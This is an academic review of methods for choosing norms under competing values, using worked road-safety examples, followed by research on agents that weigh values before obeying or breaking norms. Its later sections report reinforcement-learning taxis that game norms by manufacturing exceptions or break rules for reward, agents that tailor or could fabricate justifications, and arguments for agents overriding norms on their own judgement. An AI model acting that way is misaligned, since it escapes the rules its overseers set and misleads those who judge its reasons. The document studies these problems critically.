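Suppose the road authority has four candidates for the minimum gap between delivery vans. It now states the gap in seconds, so that the required distance grows with speed. At 90 km/h, one second is 25 metres. The scores are invented and run from −1 to 1:

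| Minimum gap | Sustainability | Safety | Average of the two | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.10 | −0.7 |
| 1.0 s | 0.6 | 0.1 | **0.35** | 0.1 |
| 1.5 s | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 | **0.2** |
| 2.0 s | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | −0.3 |

### The Pareto front

Some options can be dropped before anyone decides how much each value matters. By the standard definition, which Riad and colleagues use, norm N dominates norm M if

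score(N, v) ≥ score(M, v) for every value v, and score(N, v) > score(M, v) for at least one

The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. All four gaps are on it, because each longer gap is safer and less sustainable than the one before. Suppose the authority also considered a 2.5-second gap and found that it scored −0.6 for sustainability and 0.7 for safety, because other cars kept cutting into the space. The 2.0-second gap scores higher on both values, so the authority can rule out 2.5 seconds.

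An option can be ruled out if another is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Nobody who cares about those values should object to this, but it usually leaves several options, known as the Pareto front. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a study of how far donated livers should travel in the United States. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies, identified those on the Pareto front for total deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance, and left the choice among them to policymakers.

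### Weighted sums

The commonest way to get a single answer is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results:

total(N) = w₁ × score(N, v₁) + w₂ × score(N, v₂) + …

The designer chooses the norm with the highest total. Self-driving cars use the same method throughout a journey. According to Wang, the planning software combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one number, and engineers tune the weights on test scenarios. No one claims that these weights are a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear which risks.

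With equal weights, the authority chooses 1.0 second. To see what other weights would do, let w be the weight on safety and 1 − w the weight on sustainability:

| Minimum gap | Total | Chosen when |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.9 − 1.6w | w is below about 0.27 |
| 1.0 s | 0.6 − 0.5w | w is between about 0.27 and 0.5625 |
| 1.5 s | 0.2 + 0.2w | never |
| 2.0 s | −0.3 + 1.1w | w is above 0.5625 |

The 1.5-second gap beats 1.0 only if w, the weight on safety, is above 0.571, and beats 2.0 only if w is below 0.556. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the 1.5-second gap is never chosen. If the authority raises w from 0.56 to 0.57, the minimum gap doubles from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds.

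*ParetoChat* (2026), which presents a chat interface for choices of this kind, calls such an option "unsupported". On a graph of the two scores, a straight line from the 1.0-second gap to the 2.0-second gap passes through a safety score of 0.411 where sustainability is 0.2. The 1.5-second gap scores 0.4 there, just below the line, and a weighted sum can only pick points on the outer edge. With a safety score of 0.42, the 1.5-second gap would have been the best choice for some weights, so an error of 0.02 in one score can decide whether a weighted sum ever selects a compromise.

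*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) shows the same jump on a front that curves inwards along its whole length. As the weights changed, the weighted sum switched from one end of the front to the other without selecting any point in between. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) therefore describes the method as problematic for anyone who does not know the shape of the front beforehand.

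Rejecting the 1.5-second gap, as a weighted sum does, is defensible where a designer can mix options freely. If the authority required 1.0 second on five days out of nine and 2.0 seconds on the other four, the average scores would be 0.2 for sustainability and 0.411 for safety, slightly better than 1.5 seconds every day. On a motorway, however, a minimum gap that changed from day to day would confuse other drivers, and a good average would not help someone who crashed on a day when the minimum was 1.0 second.

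### Strict priority and minimum thresholds

An authority that puts safety first can compare the gaps on safety alone and turn to sustainability only to break ties. Under this rule, known as lexicographic order, N is better than M if

safety(N) > safety(M), or safety(N) = safety(M) and sustainability(N) > sustainability(M)

The rule selects 2.0 seconds. But it would also select a 4-second gap that scored 0.81 for safety and −0.9 for sustainability, using much more fuel for a safety gain of 0.01. The second value counts only when safety scores tie exactly, which is rare when scores are precise.

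On a short list of options, a large enough weight has the same effect as strict priority. Here, any safety weight above 0.5625 is large enough. This no longer holds if the authority may choose any gap, down to the millisecond. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) shows that no formula that merges the objectives into a single score can reproduce strict priority when options vary continuously. However heavily the formula weights safety, two gaps can differ so little in safety that a small saving in fuel outweighs the difference. For agents that learn from rewards, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes ethical embedding, a technique that merges several objectives into one reward so that the ethical ones take priority.

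A minimum threshold is less extreme. The authority decides how much safety is enough, and then picks the most sustainable gap that provides it:

choose the N with the highest sustainability(N), among those with safety(N) ≥ t

A threshold of 0 gives a gap of 1.0 second, 0.3 gives 1.5 seconds and 0.5 gives 2.0 seconds. The rule can therefore select the gap that no weighting selects. *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) notes that, in general, varying such limits finds parts of the Pareto front that weighted sums miss, but takes more computation. Sileno and Zurek see law itself as a set of minimum levels of value that society expects everyone to maintain.

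Thresholds set an arbitrary cutoff. With t at 0.3, a gap that scores 0.29 for safety fails however much fuel it saves, and scoring above 0.3 brings no further advantage. A designer who sets a threshold for every value may find that no option passes them all. None of the four gaps scores at least 0.3 for both values.

### Raising the worst-served value

The authority could instead judge each gap by whichever value it serves worse:

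choose the N with the highest min(safety(N), sustainability(N))

This rule selects 1.5 seconds, whose lower score is 0.2. Montes and Sierra used the same rule when searching for the most compatible tax norms.

*Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023) treats each objective as a cost, multiplies it by a weight, and minimizes the largest product. A designer can recover the whole Pareto front, including the parts that weighted sums miss, by repeating this with every set of weights.

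The rule compares gaps only by their lowest score. A gap that scored 0.2 for both values would therefore tie with the 1.5-second gap, which is equally sustainable but safer, so a designer needs a tie-break, such as comparing the second-worst scores. Large gains in one value can also leave the decision unchanged. If better engines raised the sustainability score of the 1.0-second gap from 0.6 to 1.0, the authority would still reject it because its safety score is 0.1.

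### Choosing a whole set of norms

Authorities often have to choose many norms at once, and each extra candidate norm doubles the number of possible sets. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) expresses this choice as a linear program, a standard problem of maximising a sum subject to limits, which software can solve. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) develops the method and tests how fast it runs.

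For each candidate norm i, the program has a variable xᵢ that equals 1 if the authority adopts the norm and 0 if not. Two norms that should not be adopted together get the constraint

xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1

This applies to norms that contradict each other, to norms that are interchangeable, and to a general norm and a narrower one it already covers. Another constraint keeps the total cost within a budget. The program then maximises a weighted sum of how many of the proposed norms the chosen set represents, how little it costs, and how well it supports the society's values.

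To measure the last of these, Serramia and colleagues give each value a utility that depends on its place in the society's order of preference:

utility of a value = ε + the utilities of the values immediately below it

Here ε is a random number between 0 and 1 that makes ties unlikely. A norm's support is a sum over all values, where each term is the degree to which the norm promotes that value (from −1 to 1) multiplied by the value's utility.

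Their example is border control at an airport. One norm lets all passengers cross freely, which fully promotes free movement and fully demotes safety. The other norms make passengers register a passport or fill in a form, with the opposite effects. For a society that prefers free movement, the paper reports two best solutions, which combine free crossing with a form either for locals or for visitors. This does not follow from the formula. If ε₁ and ε₂ are the random numbers for free movement and safety, the utilities are ε₁ + ε₂ and ε₂, so

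support for free crossing = (ε₁ + ε₂) − ε₂ = ε₁

support for any form = ε₂ − (ε₁ + ε₂) = −ε₁

Adding a form always lowers the total, and the best solution is free crossing alone.

The speed tests used randomly generated problems with randomly assigned values rather than this example. The software took a median of 1.7 seconds to choose among 500 norms, 6.8 seconds for 1,000 and just under four minutes for 5,000. Including values added at most 14% to the median time. The researchers had in mind websites such as Parlement et Citoyens, where French citizens had made 1,411 proposals for legislation by November 2017. A computer can easily handle that many, so the difficulty lies in the scores and utilities that people enter.

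### Many minor norms against one important one

Adding up utilities can go against the preferences they are meant to express. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) shows this with a larger version of the airport example. One norm, free crossing, promotes free movement, and six others, all incompatible with it, promote safety. The society again prefers free movement, so the 2018 method, without its random numbers, gives free movement a utility of 2 and safety a utility of 1. Free crossing therefore scores 2, but three of the safety norms (showing a passport, passing a security check and filling in a customs form) score 3 together, so the program adopts them instead of free crossing.

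In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar call norms "mediocre" if they neither promote nor demote the most preferred value but gain a little utility from less preferred ones. Enough mediocre norms can together outweigh a norm that promotes the most preferred value.

The airport is a poor example of this, because a passport check demotes free movement and the 2018 method can count that. Each safety norm would then score 1 − 2 = −1 and free crossing would score 2 − 1 = 1, so the sum would lead to the right choice. It leads to the wrong choice in the 2020 example because the 2020 version records only what a norm promotes.

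The problem does arise, however, when the minor norms are neutral towards the preferred value. Suppose the road authority can afford to enforce either the minimum gap, which promotes safety, or three cheap rules that vans must be clean, quiet and free of advertising, which make the roadside more pleasant. If safety has a utility of 2 and pleasantness 1, the three cheap rules have a total utility of 3 and are chosen over the minimum gap.

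Serramia and colleagues avoid this by using only the order of the values. They rank the norms according to the values they promote, and then describe each set of norms by a list of counts:

counts(set) = (number of norms from the top rank, number from the second rank, …)

The set with the higher first number wins, and later numbers matter only if the earlier ones are equal. Free crossing, with counts of (1, 0), therefore beats the three safety norms, with (0, 3). A linear program can still find the winning set if the weights differ enough. Free crossing gets a weight of 7, one more than the six safety norms could score together, and weights set this way provably always agree with the ranking.

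The ranking method applies strict priority to sets of norms and has the same fault: if free movement ranks above safety, allowing free crossing would outweigh a thousand safety norms. The method also records only whether a norm promotes a value, not how much, so a customs form for locals counts as much towards safety as a form for everyone. Serramia and colleagues suggest labels for several degrees of promotion and demotion, which would help distinguish such norms. If the society values safety and free movement equally, the method counts norms instead, and the three safety norms win because they are more numerous.

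*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (2023) returned to weighted sums. Its weights rise so steeply with a value's rank that, within a single norm, each value outweighs all the lower-ranked ones. However, several minor norms can still add up to outweigh a more important one.

### Searching for the whole front

A designer can also compute the Pareto front and look at the available trade-offs before deciding on weights. Riad and colleagues do this for the simulated tax society of Montes and Sierra. Their first experiment has two objectives, equality and fairness, where fairness again means that tax evaders end up in the poorest fifth. The second adds an objective for each of three wealth groups. The richest fifth wants a larger share of all wealth, the next fifth wants to gain as much as possible from the common fund, and the poorest fifth wants a low tax rate. These three objectives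 are closer to private interests than to general standards like safety.

Evolutionary algorithms suit this task because they work with a whole population of solutions at once. The researchers ran four of them 30 times each and compared the results in two ways. Hypervolume measures the space between the solutions found and a worst-case point, so a larger figure is better. The second measure is the distance from the best front that all the algorithms found together, so a smaller figure is better. The averages were:

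| Algorithm | Two values: hypervolume | Two values: distance | Five values: hypervolume | Five values: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| SPEA2 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| MOEA/DD | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| MOMBI2 | 0.03 | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

With two values, the first three algorithms were statistically tied, while most of MOMBI2's solutions were dominated. With five values, MOMBI2 tied with MOEA/DD for the largest hypervolume, though MOEA/DD came closer to the best front. A designer who ran only one algorithm could easily mistake its failures for a real conflict between values.

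To show what each priority would cost, Riad and colleagues picked the solution that scored highest for each objective in turn. Each row below is one solution from the five-value experiment:

| Put first | Equality | Fairness | Richest fifth's share of wealth | Next fifth's gain from the fund | Low tax for the poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 1.00 | 6.5 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Fairness | 0.76 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
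| Richest fifth's share | −0.60 | 6.9 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Next fifth's gain | −0.49 | 2.8 | 0.86 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Low tax for the poorest | −0.23 | 6.2 | 0.65 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

The published formula cannot give a fairness score above 1, so the fairness figures must be on a different scale and can be compared only with one another.

Putting the richest fifth first gives that group 99.9% of all wealth and taxes the poorest at 98%. Other priorities require almost no sacrifice. When low tax for the poorest comes first, the second-richest group still gains almost as much as it can. The solution that scores highest on one value can also score lower than necessary on another. The solution in the fairness row has an equality score of 0.76, but another of the ten best solutions for fairness kept equality within 0.03% of its maximum.

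In the two-value experiment, putting fairness first left equality at 0.9999, while putting equality first cut fairness from 7 to 4.4. This casts doubt on the conflict Montes and Sierra seemed to find between the two. Both scores would be close to their maximum if everyone had almost the same wealth and the evaders had slightly less than the rest. But because the fairness scale is unexplained, it is hard to tell whether any norms within the model's limits would produce such a society.

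Riad and colleagues leave the final choice to a human decision-maker, who must prioritise one or more objectives. In a later version, the simulated citizens vote. Each citizen picks a random norm to care about, such as its own group's share of the fund, and votes for the solution that does best on it. The votes therefore concern particular norms rather than equality or fairness. The winning solution in the two-value case scored 0.86 for equality and 0.80 for fairness, which the researchers present as an improvement on the norms that Montes and Sierra optimised for one value at a time. However, the comparison is unfair because evaders are caught 92% of the time under the winning norms, although the model is supposed to cap that rate at 50%.

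### Values without a common scale

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that many human values have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies this argument to AI and concludes that designers cannot find the correct weights for liberty, equality or mercy because none exist.

Wang states the objection more exactly, in terms of options rather than values. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The usual test is the small improvement test. Suppose the authority cannot say whether a 1.0-second or a 2.0-second gap is better, and then learns that the 1.0-second gap saves slightly more fuel than it thought. If the two gaps had been equally good, the extra saving would make the 1.0-second gap better, so if the authority is still undecided, they were incommensurable.

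Values of very different kinds do not always produce such cases. Fuel and human lives have little in common, but saving a spoonful of fuel is clearly not worth a fatal crash. The objection applies only where the gains and losses are more evenly matched.

Weighted sums fail the small improvement test. At a safety weight of 0.5625, the 1.0-second and 2.0-second gaps tie, and raising the sustainability of the first from 0.60 to 0.61 breaks the tie. A weighted sum can rank two options or treat them as equal, but it cannot represent them as incommensurable. This limitation affects the 2018 norm-selection method, which lets a society declare two values incomparable, but the random numbers in its utilities then determine which one counts for more.

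Raising the worst-served value requires no weights, but it still depends just as much on a common scale. The authority prefers a gap of 1.5 seconds to one of 1.0 second because the sustainability score of 0.2 at 1.5 seconds is higher than the safety score of 0.1 at 1.0 second. If it had graded sustainability more cautiously, giving each gap 40% of the sustainability score in the table, the 1.5-second gap would have scored 0.08 and the rule would have chosen 1.0 second.

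Giving safety strict priority over sustainability requires no common scale for the two, because it assumes that the smallest gain in safety outweighs any loss of sustainability. This is a much stronger assumption than setting any particular weight. The 2020 ranking method makes a similar assumption, and requires the society to decide, for every pair of values, which comes first or whether they are equal.

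Thresholds are easier to defend because the authority can justify a minimum level of safety in terms of safety alone, for example by how long a van takes to brake. A trade-off remains, since raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.11 moves the choice from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds and lowers sustainability by 0.4. But the authority can make that decision without claiming to know how much fuel a unit of safety is worth.

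The Pareto front also needs no common scale, but it does not narrow the options to one. Wang adds that it cannot identify the hard cases either, because two options on the front may be incommensurable, equally good, or so unequal that nobody would hesitate between them. According to *The Specification Trap*, a system that has to act must pick one point on the front, and can do so only with implicit weights, by an arbitrary tie-break or by asking a person each time. Thresholds are a counterexample, since a safety threshold of 0.3 selects the 1.5-second gap for a stated reason, and no set of weights would select it.

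Wang suggests keeping weighted sums but using many sets of weights, covering the whole range that a reasonable person could accept. If one option scores highest under all of them, the system chooses it. Otherwise, the system reports a hard choice. Suppose the authority considers any safety weight from 0.3 to 0.5 acceptable. A gap of 1.0 second scores highest throughout that range, so the choice is easy even though the exact weight is unknown. If the acceptable range is 0.5 to 0.65, 1.0 second scores highest under some weights and 2.0 seconds under others. Slightly improving either gap does not change this, so the proposal passes the small improvement test.

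It shares one weakness with weighted sums. If the system lists only the options that come first under some acceptable weight, it will offer the authority gaps of 1.0 and 2.0 seconds but not 1.5. Comparing the gaps in pairs avoids this, since 1.5 seconds scores better than 1.0 under some weights in the range and better than 2.0 under others. The authority also has to decide where the acceptable range ends, which may be as hard as choosing a weight. Wang explores the idea only conceptually and has not tested its feasibility.

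A minority of philosophers think choices are hard only because people do not know which option is better. If they are right, correct weights may exist, but a designer who does not know them still has the same reason to try a range of weights.

Wang accepts that a self-driving car cannot refer every hard choice to its passenger, because many arise in traffic, with no time to ask. A road authority setting a minimum gap has months to decide. If acceptable weights lead to different answers, it can consult the people affected and settle the question before the vans are on the road.

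## Agents that weigh values before obeying a norm

Even a norm an authority has chosen carefully will sometimes require the wrong thing. An agent in such a case can obey anyway, or it can consult the values behind the norm and decide whether to break it. Researchers have argued for agents that consult values, tested some in simulations, and trained learning programs to do part of what such agents do.

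### The argument for breaking norms

Bench-Capon and Modgil set out the case in 2017. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People make norms to serve values. A ban on vehicles in a park, for example, protects the people who use the park.
2. Nobody who writes a norm can foresee every situation. Most birds can fly, but the list of exceptions (penguins, injured birds, birds with their feet set in concrete) never ends, and rules of conduct are no different.
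3. There will therefore be situations in which compliance harms the value that the norm serves. If somebody has a heart attack in the middle of the park, bollards that keep out cars also keep out the ambulance.
4. The usual ways of securing compliance make this worse, because regimentation rules out justified violations and sanctions discourage them.
5. The wording of the norm does not mark these situations, because its author did not foresee them. An agent can recognise them only by considering what the norm is for.
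6. An agent that acts in the real world therefore needs values, an acceptable order among them, and the ability to work out how its actions affect them.

They do not expect an agent to reason like this all the time. Following the philosopher R. M. Hare, they see norms as stored conclusions that usually work well. In an unusual case, the agent thinks the problem through from the beginning and can then store the answer as an exception to the norm.

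The first four steps are hard to dispute. The fifth is easier to challenge, since an agent could detect an unusual situation and ask a person, or the authority could add "except in an emergency" to every norm. But in traffic there is often no time to ask, and an agent given a general exception still needs values to decide what counts as an emergency.

The sixth step has a gap because an agent needs a model of the world to work out the effects of its actions, and the people who build the model can't foresee everything, just like the people who write norms. If the model does not include heart attacks, the agent will not recognize that one puts someone's safety at stake, whatever its values are. Bench-Capon and Modgil build the models for their examples by hand, so they leave open how a program would build one for an unforeseen situation.

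### A van and an ambulance

Their method has three stages: formulating the problem, deciding what to believe about it, and choosing an option. Suppose a delivery van is in the outer lane of the motorway, in traffic moving at 10 km/h, when an ambulance comes up behind it. The van can clear the lane only by moving into the inner lane, 5 metres behind another van. The law requires a 30-metre gap, and this time the road authority has written no rule about ambulances.

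In the first stage, the van lists its options and labels each with the values it demotes, which may depend on what the van ahead does:

| Van's action | Demoted if the van ahead keeps moving | Demoted if the van ahead stops suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the outer lane | Patient's safety | Patient's safety |
| Move over at 10 km/h | None | None |
| Accelerate into the space | None | Other road users' safety |
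| Pull onto the central verge, where a crew is working | Crew's safety | Crew's safety |

In the second stage, the van forms beliefs about the speed of the traffic, the source of the siren and what the van ahead will probably do. Suppose its brakes take half a second to respond and then slow it by 5 metres per second every second. From 10 km/h it needs about 2 metres to stop, so a gap of 5 metres is enough even if the van ahead stops instantly. From 90 km/h it would need 75 metres, so the same violation would be reckless.

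In the third stage, the van turns its reasons into arguments that attack one another. "Move over, to protect the patient" conflicts with "Stay, because a camera will record the violation and the company will have to pay". Whether an attack succeeds depends on how the agent ranks the values behind the two arguments:

x defeats y if x attacks y and the value behind x ranks at least as high as the value behind y

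A van will move over if it ranks safety above its owner's money and stay if it ranks them the other way. Either choice follows the method correctly, so the quality of the decision depends on the ranking somebody gave the van.

The van also uses these labels to decide how to break the norm. Moving over at 10 km/h demotes no value, so it is better than accelerating or using the verge. The authority could then add an exception that lets vans go below 30 metres at walking pace to clear a lane for an ambulance.

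### Elessar: choosing for several people

The van ranked values in a single order, but an agent's action often affects people who rank them differently. Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) design agents for this situation in *Elessar*. Their example is a phone app that decides who may see its user's location. Frank has promised his mother, Grace, that she will always know where he is when away from home. In Times Square he meets his uncle Harold, who forbids him to share Harold's location publicly. Frank cares most about pleasure and social recognition, which public sharing promotes, while Harold cares most about privacy.

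The agent first scores how well each action serves each value of each person. It takes norms into account here, by considering how far the action complies with them and what sanctions would follow. It then calculates what each person loses on each value, compared with the best available action for that value:

loss = weight × (best score − score of this action) / (best score − worst score)

If every action serves a value equally well, the loss is zero. For each action a, let S(a) be the sum of all the losses and R(a) the largest single loss. The agent rescales both to run from 0 for the best action to 1 for the worst, and combines them:

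Q(a) = k × rescaled S(a) + (1 − k) × rescaled R(a)

The action with the lowest Q is the best. A high k favours the group's total, and a low k favours avoiding any one large loss. With k at 0.5, the example gives these results:

| Share with | Frank's losses | Harold's losses | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | **0.17** |

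The agent shares the location only with Grace, which keeps Frank's promise and respects Harold's prohibition. If k were above 0.75, it would share the location with everyone and break the prohibition. The norms therefore influence the agent's choice but do not determine it. Ajmeri and colleagues intend this and do not enforce compliance.

They base R on the philosopher John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off person as well off as possible. But R is the largest loss on a single value, not the largest total loss to one person. Frank loses 2 on pleasure, 2 on recognition and 1 on security, and only one of the 2s counts toward R. If R were the largest total loss to one person, it would be 5 for sharing with Grace only and 4 for each of the other two actions, and the agent would share with everyone.

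The result also depends on how strongly people say they feel. Harold's privacy has a weight of 4. If the weight were 1.5, the agent would share with everyone, so a companion who cares only moderately could prevent that by exaggerating.

To test the design, the researchers surveyed 58 university students, 81% of them men, about their attitudes to privacy and the sharing policies they would choose in different settings. They then simulated 580 agents, each based on one respondent. The agents moved among eight places, such as an airport, a library and a drug rehabilitation centre, and decided whether to share their location with everyone, friends, companions or nobody. The researchers compared Elessar with three other strategies: following only the main user's preferences, choosing the most restrictive policy, and choosing the policy that most people present preferred. They ran each simulation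 three times for 2,000 steps.

| Strategy | Average experience | Worst individual experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | **1.305** | **−0.568** | **0.279** |
| Main user only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Majority | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Fairness here is 1 divided by the gap between the best-off and worst-off users over a period, so higher is better. Elessar's average was only 2% above that of majority choice, but its worst individual experience was about half as bad. The most restrictive policy did worst on all three measures. In a simulated society where most users cared little about privacy, majority choice had a slightly better average than Elessar (1.387 against 1.383), but the worst-off users still fared worse under majority choice.

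The researchers calculated these experiences from numbers they had assigned to the respondents' values, and Elessar's formula is designed to score well on such numbers. The test therefore shows that the formula works as intended but is weak evidence that real users would be happier. None of the measures counts broken norms, so the experiment also does not show whether the agents broke the right ones.

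### Exanna: giving reasons and judging them

*Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* presents Exanna, a design for agents that can explain to the agents around them why they broke a norm. In its opening example, Bella comes to the office without a mask. She could explain that the office has no mask rule, that the risk of infection is low and that masks give her eczema. Her colleague Alice cares about health, so Bella can satisfy her by mentioning the low risk, without revealing her skin condition.

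An Exanna agent learns rules such as "if there is no risk and I am with a colleague, do not wear a mask". When it acts on a rule, it gives the rule's conditions as its reason, but leaves out private facts that are unrelated to its own values or the observer's. The observer adds the stated facts to its own beliefs and works out what it would do. If it would do the same, it accepts the reason and rewards the agent. Otherwise it rejects the reason and imposes a penalty, which ranges from 0.25 for a stranger to 1 for a family member.

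The researchers simulated a pandemic with 200 agents, half of whom valued only health and half only freedom. The agents moved among homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital, and decided at each meeting whether to wear a mask. The researchers compared Exanna with two other societies, one where agents gave all their information as reasons and one where they gave their full rules. They ran each society ten times for 30,000 steps.

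| Measure | All information | Full rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Average payoff, from −3 to 3 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Share of private information withheld | 0 | almost 0 | 0.25 |
| Deviation from own goal, from 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The gain in accepted reasons is small, and observers still rejected four reasons in ten. The privacy result follows largely from the design, since agents in the first society had to reveal everything. The rise in payoff is more interesting. Exanna agents at first received more penalties than the others but soon learned to give way. Some norms appeared only in their society, including one where agents who preferred not to wear a mask wore one with colleagues at the office.

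This experiment is less informative about weighing values because each agent had a weight of 1 on one value and 0 on the other, so none had to balance health against freedom. The agents also knew which value every other agent held, which people usually have to guess.

### Learning to follow norms

Elessar's agents calculate each decision from scores. A reinforcement-learning agent instead learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Luxembourg, Benoît Alcaraz trains such an agent to obey norms that have exceptions. The agent is a taxi, and its training repeats four steps:

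1. The taxi acts, and a program called the judge turns the resulting situation into simple facts, such as "stopped" and "on the road".
2. Models of the stakeholders, called avatars, argue about whether each norm applies. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis may stop on the road to pick up passengers. The police avatar replies that this exception lapses when there is a parking space nearby.
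3. If the norm survives the argument and the taxi has not complied with it, the judge reports a violation.
4. The taxi updates two separate predictions for the action: the total reward and the number of violations that will follow.

The trained taxi gives strict priority to avoiding violations and uses expected reward only to break ties. In one of Alcaraz's examples, a customer is waiting beside a road with a speed limit of 50 km/h, and there is a parking space nearby:

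| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the space at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive to the space at 50 km/h | **60** | 0 |
| Drive to the space at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives to the space at 50 km/h. It earned 77 of a possible 79 points in a simple simulated town after two million training steps, without breaking any norm. Alcaraz also tried a version that tolerates a set number of expected violations. With the tolerance at one, the taxi cut across a pavement to save time.

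During training, the avatars settle what counts as an exception to the norm. The strict taxi does not weigh values as Bench-Capon and Modgil propose, and it may not decide for itself that a norm has become pointless. This makes the taxi easier to control, but it can handle an unforeseen emergency only if the avatars' arguments cover it. The version with a tolerance is more flexible, but it broke the norm to earn more reward rather than to protect a more important value.

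### Groups of language-model agents

Language models acquire some knowledge of human norms from their training text, and Alcaraz describes two systems that use it. GALAD, an agent for text-based games, uses a specially trained language model to limit itself to socially acceptable actions. It reduced harmful behaviour by 25% compared with earlier methods while doing 4% better at the games. In EvolutionaryAgent, a simulated observer gives the agents questionnaires about current norms, and the agents that conform best are the most likely to pass on their traits.

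In *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) survey more than 200 publications on language-model agents and values. They distinguish top-down methods, which start from stated principles, from bottom-up methods, which learn values from human behaviour. They prefer top-down methods because the principles can be inspected and behavioural data can be biased. They also argue that when several agents work together, alignment depends on how the agents interact and who is responsible for what, as well as on each agent's training.

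The survey by Zeng and colleagues sorts values into three levels: universal values, those of a country or industry, and those of an organisation. Higher levels constrain lower ones. This would give the van the right answer about the ambulance, since a patient's safety is a universal value and avoiding fines is a company value. It would not help the authority choose between safety and sustainability if both are universal. The survey also leaves out individuals' values, the ones Elessar and Exanna use.

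Experiments on whole communities of such agents are recent. *Human Values Matter* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate a community and examines how misaligned values affect its collective behaviour. The agents' values come from Schwartz's list of ten, and their choices include whether to commit to a factory as their workplace. One of the values is conformity, which the study defines partly as restraint from actions likely to violate social expectations or norms. An agent with this value weighs obedience alongside its other values. If it preferred conformity strongly enough, it would keep its distance from the van ahead and block the ambulance, even if it also cared about the patient.

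*TerraLingua* (2026) studies norms that language-model agents develop among themselves. In most conditions, agents could leave artifacts that others could see and reuse. The highest rate of norms, 0.63 per community, occurred in a condition without visible artifacts. The researchers conclude that agents can pass on norms by talking, but take the high rate as a sign that the norms did not last. That inference is indirect, because those communities may have produced more norms. If it is right, agents need a lasting record of their norms before any of them can reliably follow a norm or decide to break it.

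### Can such an agent excuse anything?

An agent that may break norms is harder to predict. Bench-Capon and Modgil say that norms are useful partly because they help agents predict how others will act. If two vans break a norm to make way for an ambulance, they may move into the same space and hit each other.

An agent may also find a value to excuse whatever it wants to do. In one of Bench-Capon and Modgil's variants of the fable, the ant has promised to pay the grasshopper for singing, but the harvest fails. The ant can pay and starve, or keep its food and let the grasshopper starve, and they think either choice can be justified. They also accept that, by the same method, a driver who cares enough about getting ahead would pull out in front of an oncoming car. They therefore require the agent's order of values to be acceptable to the society in which it acts. This rules out the reckless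 driver but doesn't settle cases like the ant's, because they allow that more than one order may be acceptable.

A learning agent can get around a norm by bringing about an exception to it. In one version of Alcaraz's simulation, a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, and lateness excused speeding. The taxi learned to wait until evening before picking up its passenger, so that it could speed without breaking a norm. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and suggests that the agent should first minimise violations, then minimise its use of exceptions that it brought about itself. The agent counts as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely.

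Alcaraz tested three versions of this remedy on six small problems. In one problem, a tram gains by lingering at a stop to collect more passengers and then speeding because it is late. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one of the six problems, while the three versions behaved correctly in four, five and all six. The most successful version needs a designer to mark which situations achieve a goal. Alcaraz also wrote the problems to fit his definition of norm avoidance, so the perfect score does not show that the definition covers every way of avoiding a norm. He notes that it misses cases where two agents create exceptions for each other.

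One reply to the objection is to demand a justification for every violation. Exanna shows that agents can exchange reasons and reject some of them, but its observers believe the facts they are given, so a van could justify a violation by inventing an ambulance. Agents also tailor their reasons to the audience. When two agents that value freedom meet, the one without a mask leaves the risk of infection out of its explanation. An observer's acceptance therefore doesn't establish that a reason was good. Alcaraz's design allows a more independent check, because investigators can reconnect the avatars after an accident and work out which norms applied at the time without relying on the taxi's account.

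Sanctions are another safeguard. Ajmeri and colleagues admit that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones, and suggest sanctions and a form of guilt as remedies. In the Exanna simulation, penalties taught agents to give way. But penalties also discourage justified violations, so the authority could waive the fine for a van that made way for an ambulance, as Slavkovik and colleagues suggest for the taxi with the sick passenger. If it waived the fine only when records confirmed the emergency, the company would have a reason to keep good records and could not avoid the fine by inventing an ambulance.

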